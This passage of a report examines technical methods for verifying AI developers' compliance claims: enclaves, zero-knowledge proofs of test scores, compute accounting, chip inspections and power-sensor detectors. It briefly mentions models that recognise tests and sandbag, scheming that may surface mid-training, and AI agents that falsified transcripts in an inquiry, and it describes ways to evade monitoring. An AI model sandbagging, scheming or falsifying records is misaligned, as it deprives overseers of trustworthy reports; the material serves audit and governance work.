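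### Inspecting activations inside the enclave

The Gemini evaluators saw only the model's answers, which may not be enough. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists problems that tests of this kind can't reliably detect, including suppressed capabilities and dangerous knowledge that the developer tried but failed to remove. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also argues that evaluators need to look at a model's internals, but developers rarely allow this, according to Brundage and colleagues. The law doesn't settle how much access evaluators should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

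In 2026 Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested whether an evaluator could record a model's activations inside an enclave. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and recorded the activations with vllm-lens, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave slowed activation recording by 33% to 38% and ordinary inference by about 5% to 7%. They work at Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave.

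Most of the difference arises because vllm-lens can't use the main remedy for an enclave's delays, which is to have the GPU replay a stored series of commands. The tool runs a small piece of Python code after each layer to copy out the activations, and a replay would skip that code. It therefore turns replay off, so the CPU has to send every command separately.

The table separates the effects. The times appear to come from a different model, because the post lists the slowdowns for GLM-5.1 separately.

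| How the model ran | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from enclave | Same slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 6.7% |
| Replay off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | – |
| Replay off, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33.4% |

Turning off replay causes nearly all the extra slowdown, and copying the activations adds only a few percentage points. But the percentages understate the total slowdown from inspection, because the baseline without replay is already slow. Recording activations inside the enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as ordinary inference without an enclave. This is probably acceptable for an evaluator running a few thousand prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers under inspection, which would recover some of the speed.

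GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer needed to keep them secret in this trial. The trial is a laboratory prototype and leaves open how to show an evaluator the activations without revealing the weights. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). An evaluator who sees that the input (1, 0) produces (1, 3) and the input (0, 1) produces (2, 4) has learned the whole matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 4,096 input-output pairs with linearly independent inputs are enough in principle, and a single long prompt can supply that many.

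The enclave therefore has to limit what the evaluator takes away. It could let the evaluator's code read the activations but release only a summary, such as how often a pattern linked to deception appeared. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this kind, along with controls on everything that leaves the enclave. It describes the underlying enclaves as ready for production but the interface as still needing to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also notes a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use.

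### Proving a score without an enclave

A developer can also prove a test score with zero-knowledge proofs, which removes the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system for this. The developer commits to its weights *W* by publishing their hash, H(*W*). It then runs the model *f* on each test question *x*ᵢ and proves that weights with that hash produced the answer *f*(*x*ᵢ). Finally, it can combine the proofs into one, Π, and publish

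(Π, H(*W*), (1/*N*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|),

where *N* is the number of questions and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer to question *i*. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no questions with the correct answers 1, 0, 1, 1, and the model answers 1, 0, 0, 1. The differences add up to 1, so the error rate is 1/4. The combined proof shows that the rate is correct without revealing which question the model got wrong.

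Publishing the separate proofs takes less computation but reveals every answer. Competitors could train an imitation of the model on those answers, though auditors could use them to find problems that an average score would not show. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces.

The experiments were small. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 MB. The researchers also ran nanoGPT, a small language model designed to replicate GPT-2, on a sample of programming problems, and the system needed a separate proof for every token. A related system, FairProof, certifies that a model treats similar people fairly. Balan and colleagues report that FairProof takes an average of 1.17 minutes per query to produce a certificate and under two seconds to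 check one.

Newer provers could handle much larger tests. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would take about 2.6 hours to prove 1,000 test answers of the maximum length it allows, plus the time to commit to the weights. The developer would have to supply this computing time, but a delay of a few hours hardly matters for a safety test. South and colleagues suggested releasing answers immediately and proving them later. Provers cannot yet handle tests in which a model works as an agent for hours, and proofs of test results remain laboratory prototypes.

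The bigger drawback is that this method protects only the developer's secrets. The developer runs the model, so it sees the questions. An evaluator can withhold them until the developer has committed to its weights, so that the developer can't train that model on them. But the developer can still train its next model on them, so the evaluator needs new questions for every test. The evaluator also has to know the model's general architecture. Secure multi-party computation could in principle hide both the questions and the weights without an enclave, but tests by Pal and colleagues suggest that it is still too slow for large models.

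### What a valid result leaves open

Neither an enclave nor a proof can make a bad test informative. MLCommons warns that a good score on its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to grade, so the prompts differ from what real users type. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would give harmful answers to fewer than about 0.3% of prompts of the same kind. But this result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it complies.

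Keeping the test prompts secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but its developer can still train it on similar questions. For example, a developer that knows the test covers self-harm and weapons can train its model on thousands of requests about those topics. The model might then do well on the secret prompts but fail on an unfamiliar kind of request.

The model also has to read the questions, and it may recognize that it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual or hide its abilities, which is called sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) compared ten methods for detecting it. Testing only the finished model may also miss warning signs from earlier in training. According to MINT Research, the safety lab Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders also examine intermediate checkpoints, because it expects some signs of scheming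 to appear partway through training and disappear before release.

A developer can also run many valid tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard deviations above the average.

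Finally, the tested weights may not be the ones that customers use. Google supplied the weights for the Gemini test, and the technical report describes no public commitment to them. The evaluators controlled the questions and AVERI graded its own test, but they had to trust Google that the tested model was the one it sold. The pilot therefore answered question 3 only in part.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that links a model's test results to its later use. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. A second enclave, which later serves customers, loads a model only if the model's hash matches the published one, and signs each answer together with the score. If a regulator required every test to appear in the public log, developers would also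 find it harder to hide bad results.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. They expect a version with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. To fit the model in the enclave's memory, they had to compress its weights to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU, so a compressed model's score can be a poor guide to the full model's.

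They suggest repeating the test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each verifier can rely on the one it trusts. But this puts both sides' secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

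## Turning a rule into a statement that can be proved

All the methods described so far check an exact statement, such as "these weights have this hash" or "this total is at most 10²⁵". Lawmakers and companies rarely write rules that way. They ask for "adequate" cybersecurity or "appropriate" testing, which no proof system can evaluate. Somebody first has to replace the rule with something a computer can calculate, and the proof is useful only to the extent that the replacement captures what the rule was meant to require.

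### Which rules translate

The table sorts some typical requirements, starting with those that translate best.

| Requirement | Statement a developer could prove | What the statement misses |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model is the approved one | Both sets of weights have the same hash | Changes to hidden instructions or other software |
| Training compute stays below a threshold | A sum of operations is at most 10²⁵ | Computing that the developer didn't declare |
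| Creators consented to the use of their work | Every item carries a valid signed permission | Whether the signer owned the item |
| The developer removes a person's data on request | The item isn't in the committed dataset | Paraphrases and near-copies |
| Little of the training data is of a restricted kind | A classifier flags less than a set share | Whatever the classifier misses |
| The model treats people fairly | One measure of fairness is within a limit | Other measures of fairness |
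| Risk management is adequate | At most, that a risk assessment existed on a certain date | Whether the assessment is any good |

The consent rule works only for data that carries a signature, and most text on the web has none. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, an industry standard for signing media files, which lets creators attach a flag that allows or forbids AI training. But cropping a photo changes the file, so the camera's signature no longer matches. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the new image is a permitted edit of a signed original. One early system took 306 seconds to prove this for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, while a later one for redacting images takes under a second for a much larger image.

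A fairness rule can be turned into a provable statement only after somebody has chosen a definition of fairness. A lender that gives the same score to any two people with the same income and debts may still approve 60% of one group and 40% of another, if the groups' incomes differ. It could prove that it treats similar people alike and still fail a test of equal approval rates. The regulator has to decide which definition the law requires.

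For the last row, the developer could prove that it ran a certain list of tests and that the model passed them, but most of the judgment in risk management goes into choosing the list.

### A compute cap as a running sum

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, although it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

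A compute threshold translates well into a provable statement once the law specifies which operations count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 90 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Some of the text comes from an older model with 400 billion parameters, which generated 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two.

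| Activity | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 90 billion × 15 trillion | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developer's own count | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10.6 × 10²⁴ |

The model is over the EU threshold only if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. The introductory text of the AI Act counts it, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

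The counting rule also has to specify whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed, which can add two operations per parameter per token. If these count, pretraining alone takes 8 × 90 billion × 15 trillion, or 10.8 × 10²⁴, operations, which puts the model over the threshold before any fine-tuning. And if one company fine-tunes another's model, it has to add its own operations to the first company's total.

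With these choices, the statement to prove is that the total of the listed items is at most 10²⁵. A developer could prove this without revealing the total by using the running counter that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed. Only developers who say they are below the threshold would need the proof, since a developer above it can just say so.

### A data rule as a sampled share

Limits on a kind of data are harder to turn into a provable statement, because a computer can't recognize the data without making mistakes. Suppose a rule allows at most 2% of training documents to contain personal health information. The developer publishes a Merkle root of its dataset, and the verifier then picks 10,000 documents at random. The developer runs an agreed classifier on them and proves that the classifier flagged 60, or 0.6%.

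The share in the whole dataset could be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how much higher. If *n* is the sample size, *p̂* the flagged share of the sample and *p* the share the classifier would flag in the whole dataset, then

Pr(*p* ≥ *p̂* + *t*) ≤ e^(−2*nt*²).

To be wrong with probability at most δ, the verifier needs a margin of

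*t* = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. With 10,000 documents, *t* is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 1.22%. The classifier would therefore flag at most 0.6% + 1.22% = 1.82% of the dataset, which is within the limit. Reducing the chance of error to one in a trillion with the same margin would take about 92,000 documents.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true share is, and it also works for scores between 0 and 1, but its bound is loose when the share is tiny. If the classifier flags none of 10,000 documents, the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.22% on the share, while an exact calculation gives about 0.03%. For a strict limit, the verifier should use the exact calculation.

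So far the result is about flagged documents, and the rule is about documents that contain health information. Let *r* be the true share of these, *s* the fraction of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the fraction of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. Then

*p* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*), so *r* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the classifier caught 930 of 1,000 test documents known to contain health information. This is a sample too, with a margin of 3.9%, so the verifier can rely on a catch rate of only 89.1%. A cautious verifier also assumes that there were no false alarms, since any false alarms would mean that fewer of the flagged documents broke the rule. The true share could then be as high as 1.82% / 0.891, or about 2.05%, and the developer hasn't shown that it meets the limit. With 12,000 documents and the same flagged share, the figure would be 1.93%, and it would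 pass. (The confidence falls to 90%, because each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong.)

False alarms matter more when the limit is low. Suppose a rule allows 0.1% of documents to contain dangerous biology, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. A developer with a clean dataset would see about 50 flags in 10,000 documents, five times the limit. The verifier could subtract the expected false alarms, but if it knows only that their rate is between 0.4% and 0.6%, the uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points is twice the limit.

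The catch rate also holds only if nobody is trying to fool the classifier. A developer with a copy of the classifier could rewrite forbidden documents until they pass. If the classifier catches only 10% of the rewritten documents, the same 60 flags are consistent with a true share of 18%. The verifier can keep the classifier secret until the developer has committed to its dataset, but then needs a new classifier for the next dataset.

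A rule about particular items can be checked without the classifier. Balan and colleagues describe a system by Eisenhofer and colleagues that proves an item is no longer in a dataset. This suits privacy laws that give people the right to have their data deleted, but users have to check every later version of the model to make sure the developer hasn't put their data back.

Some content proofs are already affordable for small models. ZKAUDIT, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets a developer prove the result of an agreed calculation on its hidden data and weights. Balan and colleagues report costs from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a comprehensive audit of counterfactuals (what would have happened in other circumstances). ZKAUDIT handles image classifiers and recommendation models, which are far smaller than frontier language models.

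### Linking the proofs

A developer could train one model according to the rules, test a second and deploy a third, with a valid proof for each step. To prevent this, the proofs have to share commitments. Let D be the commitment to the training data, W to the weights and Q to the test questions. The developer proves three statements:

- **Training:** the declared procedure, run on the data in D, produces the weights in W.
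- **Testing:** the weights in W score 71% on the questions in Q.
- **Deployment:** the weights in W turn this prompt into this answer.

The verifier checks each proof and confirms that W is the same in all three.

Balan and colleagues extend this chain to six stages: checking the raw data, preparing it, training the model, evaluating it, deploying it, and removing data that the developer later has to delete. They advise against a single proof of all six stages. Developers might have to redesign it for each new kind of model, and every answer would need a new proof of the entire training run. Separate proofs let the developer prove training once and reuse the result.

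Most existing systems lack two links in the chain of proofs. The first is between the raw data and the training data. Developers filter the data they collect, decompress it and convert it into numbers, but a training proof normally starts from the finished dataset. If an AI classifier does the filtering, a complete chain needs a proof of the classifier's output for every document. Balan and colleagues found very little work on proving these steps.

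The second gap is between training and deployment. Proof systems differ in how they round weights to integers. One that multiplies by 256 turns a weight of 0.3712 into 95, and one that multiplies by 1,024 turns it into 380. Because the integers differ, so do their hashes, even though both proofs are about the same model. The developer can connect the two proofs with another proof that both sets of integers are correct roundings of the same weights, but nobody knows how efficient this would be for a large model. ZKAUDIT avoids the problem by using compatible proofs for training and deployment, which shows that the two can be linked.

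The chain can also break after deployment. Eisenhofer and colleagues' system can prove that a developer removed someone's data from a model, but not that customers now get the new version. Even a small fix to the weights changes their hash, so a regulator needs a rule for which changes require a new test.

Because such proofs usually reveal the model's architecture, Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator check them in private and issue a certificate. The public would then have to trust the regulator instead of the developer.

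### An audit from request to certificate

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for fitting such proofs into a company's ordinary work. In its example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model.

1. The auditor sends a request. The bank's engineers write down the purpose of the audit, the stage it covers, the model involved and the proof system they will use.
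2. The bank's software prepares the proof system and gives the auditor a verification key.
3. The bank calculates a score and proves that the declared model produced it.
4. The auditor checks the proof and records the result as "compliant" or "non compliant".

"Compliant" here means only that the bank used the declared model on approved data. The model could still discriminate illegally or give bad scores.

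The researchers tested several proof systems on small neural networks, using one eight-core machine. The table shows the average results for LeNet5, an image classifier from the 1990s with about 60,000 weights.

| Proof system | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GKR | 0.33 s | 0.09 s | 46 KB |
| SNARK | 18.8 s | 0.61 s | 0.8 KB |
| ezkl | 65.7 s | 0.10 s | 767 KB |

The choice of proof system changed proving time by a factor of almost 200. For the simplest network, ezkl was the fastest, at half a second. For a small image network, a fourth system took 43 minutes to do what the SNARK did in 0.8 seconds. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect how well programmers have tuned each tool.

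All the times in the table are acceptable for an audit that can wait a minute. But the tests covered only a model's outputs, not its training or data preparation, and no bank took part. On the maturity scale, ZKMLOps is a laboratory prototype. The example also describes ezkl as secure against quantum computers, which is doubtful. ezkl builds on halo2, a proof system that relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break.

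### What current rules ask for

In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

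*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They must also announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by that date and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the audits themselves.

The four layers neither require cryptographic evidence nor rule it out. The Accord doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or specify how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. (Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.) Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The federal government's separate framework for vetting models before release offers no guidance either, because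 the White House doesn't plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and they could start by requiring every audit report to include a hash of the weights that the auditor examined. This would take very little effort and would let later checks compare the deployed model with the audited one.

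The EU AI Act places binding duties on developers of models above its compute threshold, but it doesn't require proofs of computation. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can demand documents and examine a model through its programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means", which could include a proof. The Act's introductory text mentions cryptographic methods as one way to show where AI-generated content came from. Balan and colleagues propose that European authorities also verify proofs about the models themselves.

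Among company frameworks, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* comes closest to a statement that can be proved. It includes signed internal traffic and a prototype for checking which weights produced an output. However, it commits Anthropic only to building a tool and gives outsiders no right to demand the evidence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's wider approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

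### Would auditors learn more from direct access?

A proof establishes only the statement that someone thought to have proved. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, compute allocation and governance records, interview staff, and change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. The Hugging Face inquiry shows why this is useful, because its investigators read transcripts and discovered that AI agents had falsified some of them. Nobody would have known in advance to ask for a proof that the agents hadn't done this.

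Exact statements can also go out of date. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Replacing an outdated statement may require new proof software, whereas an auditor can reword a question during an interview.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal as an example of the deception that audits need to catch, but the scandal also shows the limits of proofs. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognize a laboratory test and reduce their emissions during it. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so the hashes would have matched. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

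The main reply is that proofs would leave auditors more time for this kind of work. In an inquiry as short as the Hugging Face one, any time investigators spent confirming that they had the right files left them less time to read those files. Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A proof that the deployed weights still match the audited ones could run every day between audits, and a mismatch would show that the old conclusion may no longer apply.

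This reply is convincing for routine facts such as hashes, compute totals and test scores. An auditor who reads a company's records also has to trust that they are complete and genuine, a weakness that proofs can fix. But developers may offer proofs instead of access, because proofs reveal less. A regulator that accepted this would have excellent evidence about the rules that can be turned into provable statements, but almost none about whether the developer manages its risks well.

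## Finding computing that nobody declared

A developer could prove that one training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations while conducting a second run, ten times as large, in another building. Everything in the proof would be true, and better cryptography wouldn't reveal the second run, because the verifier never receives a claim about it. To answer question 5, whether there is undeclared computing, the verifier needs evidence about the machines.

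A domestic regulator can search premises, demand purchase records and protect employees who report violations, but a rival state can supply a secret site with chips and electricity, keep inspectors out and punish anyone who talks. The stakes are also higher between states, because a government that limits its own AI could fall behind one that secretly carries on. The verifier has to look for unexplained work in known data centers and also search for unknown ones.

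### Balancing the books

For a known data center, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The verifier works out how much chip time was available and checks whether declared work and idle time account for nearly all of it. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The developer declares that in one 30-day month it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If training uses 40% of a chip's top speed, each chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour.

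| Item | Basis | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10,000 chips × 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
| Declared training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ / 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 4,375,000 |
| Declared inference | Logs, with samples re-run | 1,300,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | Power meters | 1,200,000 |
| **Unexplained** | | **325,000** |

The unexplained 4.5% could be a secret run or an error in the 40% estimate. If the true figure was 36%, training took 4.86 million chip-hours and all of them are accounted for. If it was 44%, training took 3.98 million, and 723,000 chip-hours are unexplained. That is enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice what DeepMind used to train its 2022 language model Chinchilla. With a million chips, 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could go unnoticed within the same margin of error, which is more than the thresholds in EU and Californian law.

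A dishonest developer would therefore claim that its training runs more slowly than it does and use the spare chip time for undeclared computing. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume training is efficient. An honest but inefficient developer could not then account for all its chip time, so they also suggest offering such developers technical help.

The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the relationship between the two is complicated. Another loophole is that recalculating intermediate results, rather than storing them, can raise the work from six to eight operations per parameter per token. A developer that claimed to recalculate them but stored them could use a quarter of the measured operations for something else. The verifier could limit how much recalculation it accepts, though this would reduce efficiency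 somewhat.

Either way, compute accounting works only if the developer actually did the work it declared. A developer could claim to have run a job twice when it ran it only once, or declare a program with steps that it never carried out. Compute accounting therefore depends on the recomputation methods that answer questions 1 and 4, and so far it is only a design.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

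A hidden run also leaves its weights in the memory of the chips it uses. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips keep a record of those weights for inspectors to find.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It saves a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run.
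3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. The two sides check the transcript on a cluster that both trust, so the verifier doesn't see the raw data.

A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of it. But a fragment has at least millions of numbers, and a different training run would be extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same ones. A developer with a secret run would have to reveal the true transcript, forge one, or refuse to cooperate, and Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt.

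The number of inspections depends on how much of the developer's computing the hidden run uses. Let *N* be the number of chips in the run, *C* the number the developer owns, and *f* the average number of snapshots per chip per day. If inspectors come every 30 days, each chip they check exposes the run with probability

*q* = (*N*/*C*)(1 − e^(−30*f*)).

To catch the run with probability *p*, they need to make this many inspections over its whole length:

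ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would keep 314 H100 GPUs busy for a year at full speed. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 of these chips and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. A chip in the run then has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot in 30 days, so *q* is 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3%. Inspectors would need 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 a month, to have a 90% chance of catching the run.

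If the developer fits the run into one month, it needs about 3,820 chips. This raises *q* to 3.6%, and the inspectors again need about 63 inspections that month. Stretching a run out therefore gains the developer almost nothing, because it uses fewer chips but gives inspectors more months to find one.

The size of the training run matters much more. With the same 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ operations) would take about 24,300 inspections a year, while catching one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ would take only 60. Shavit also considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in that world would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the number of inspections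 grows in proportion to the world's total computing power, so enforcing a fixed threshold takes more inspections every year.

These figures are for runs at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from before the run crossed the threshold proves nothing, since the developer could have stopped there.

Companies could also evade the scheme by each lending a few chips to a shared run, so an international verifier would have to sample all their chips as if they had one owner. The chips' software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, but a developer could use those for its secret run.

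Shavit's scheme, too, exists only as a design. Step 4 needs a better transcript check than any that existed when Shavit wrote, partly because someone hiding a violation starts with the true transcript, which makes forgery easier. The hashes also have to be kept in memory that the chip's owner can't erase, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists as a subject for further research.

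### Watching from outside the chip

Taps and sensors don't rely on the chip to report on itself. A network tap records traffic between servers, which a verifier can compare with the declared work. At 100 GB a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only samples. Baker and colleagues consider the analysis unsolved, because nobody yet knows how to show from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

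Kimpson (2026) tested power sensors more concretely in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamping a probe to the supply cable of one H200 GPU. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained a small language model, ran inference, did other work or sat idle. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted activity, in this case inference and idling. It flagged anything that looked different, so Kimpson didn't have to predict how a cheat might disguise training.

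The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The GPU was busy for only half an hour of that test time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is uncertain.

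The detector is most open to attack through its recordings of permitted work. It learns from one set of recordings, and a second set determines how unusual the current must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but kept it in the second, the alarm level rose so much that the detector missed all 188 bursts. It also raised no alarms during permitted work, so a verifier would not have noticed the failure. An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in the second set completely hid one kind of disguised training.

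Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the detector with known training that closely resembles permitted work. Even then, an alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which could be harmless. The disguises used in the tests didn't adapt to the detector. The tests also left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors, which mixes low-rank adaptation with other work and had cut one detector's success rate to 43%. The method is a laboratory prototype, tested on a single GPU with a model of 168 million parameters.

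### Leaving no room for other work

A memory challenge uses computational hardness directly. The verifier sets a task that the chip can finish in time only if its memory is full of the verifier's data. For example, a GPU might read its 80 GB of memory at 3,000 GB a second but receive data from the rest of the machine at only 60 GB a second.

1. The verifier sends the GPU 76 GB of random data, leaving 4 GB for the test program.
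2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a new random number.
3. The GPU has a tenth of a second to return a hash that depends on the new number and all 76 GB.

Reading the data takes an honest GPU about 0.025 seconds, which leaves time for the hashing. If the developer has moved 40 GB of the data elsewhere to make room for a model with 20 billion parameters, fetching it back takes 0.67 seconds, far beyond the limit. The developer can't compress random data, and it can't prepare the answer in advance because that depends on the new number. Calculating the answer without the data would require breaking the hash function. In a tenth of a second, the GPU can fetch at most 6 GB, so the developer has no more than about 10 GB for hidden work, including the 4 GB that the verifier left free.

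The developer could still use the whole memory between challenges and hope not to be caught. If it did so 10% of the time, 50 challenges at random moments would have a 99.5% chance of catching it at least once. But a neighboring GPU could supply the missing 40 GB in 0.044 seconds over a direct link of 900 GB a second, so the verifier has to challenge all connected GPUs at the same moment.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype of such a challenge. It uses Argon2id, a hash function designed to require a lot of memory, and sends challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes. It also ties the answer to the rounding errors typical of one GPU model, which makes it harder to pass the task to a different type of chip, though another GPU of the same model could still do it. The paper presents its measurements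 as heuristic indicators and doesn't claim they are proof.

They also tried giving the GPU timed puzzles. The GPU took longer to solve them while it was running a language model, and the delay was greater for a larger model. Running puzzles constantly uses a lot of power, whereas memory challenges take up the chip's time only occasionally.

A memory challenge that fills a chip's memory also leaves no room for declared work, so these challenges suit chips that the developer says are idle, such as those behind the 1.2 million idle chip-hours in the balance above. For a chip in use, Baker and colleagues suggest checking that most of its memory holds the declared model's weights, which the chip needs for its declared work anyway.

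### Looking for unknown sites

None of these methods works at a site the verifier doesn't know about, because the verifier has no meter to read or chip to challenge there. It first has to find the site from evidence the owner can't easily avoid leaving, because a large data center needs chips, electricity, a building and people.

Chips are the easiest of these to track, because few factories can make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 with the necessary technology. An international body could monitor those factories, follow each chip to its buyer and keep a register of owners. Inspectors would then pick chips from the register at random and ask their owners to show them. NVIDIA shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so a secret site with 10,000 of them would hold at least 0.5% of that year's output. If inspectors picked 300 chips from that year, they would have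 about a 78% chance of picking at least one that its registered owner couldn't show them.

The register wouldn't cover chips sold before it began, unless inspectors could trace them, or chips from factories that other states don't know about. Shavit suggests finding such factories by tracking the specialized machines that print circuits onto chips.

Buildings and electricity use give weaker evidence. Satellite and infrared images can reveal a large data center, but a government could put one underground, underwater or inside another kind of facility. Baker and colleagues point out that an unusual building needs more contractors, each of whom is a potential informant.

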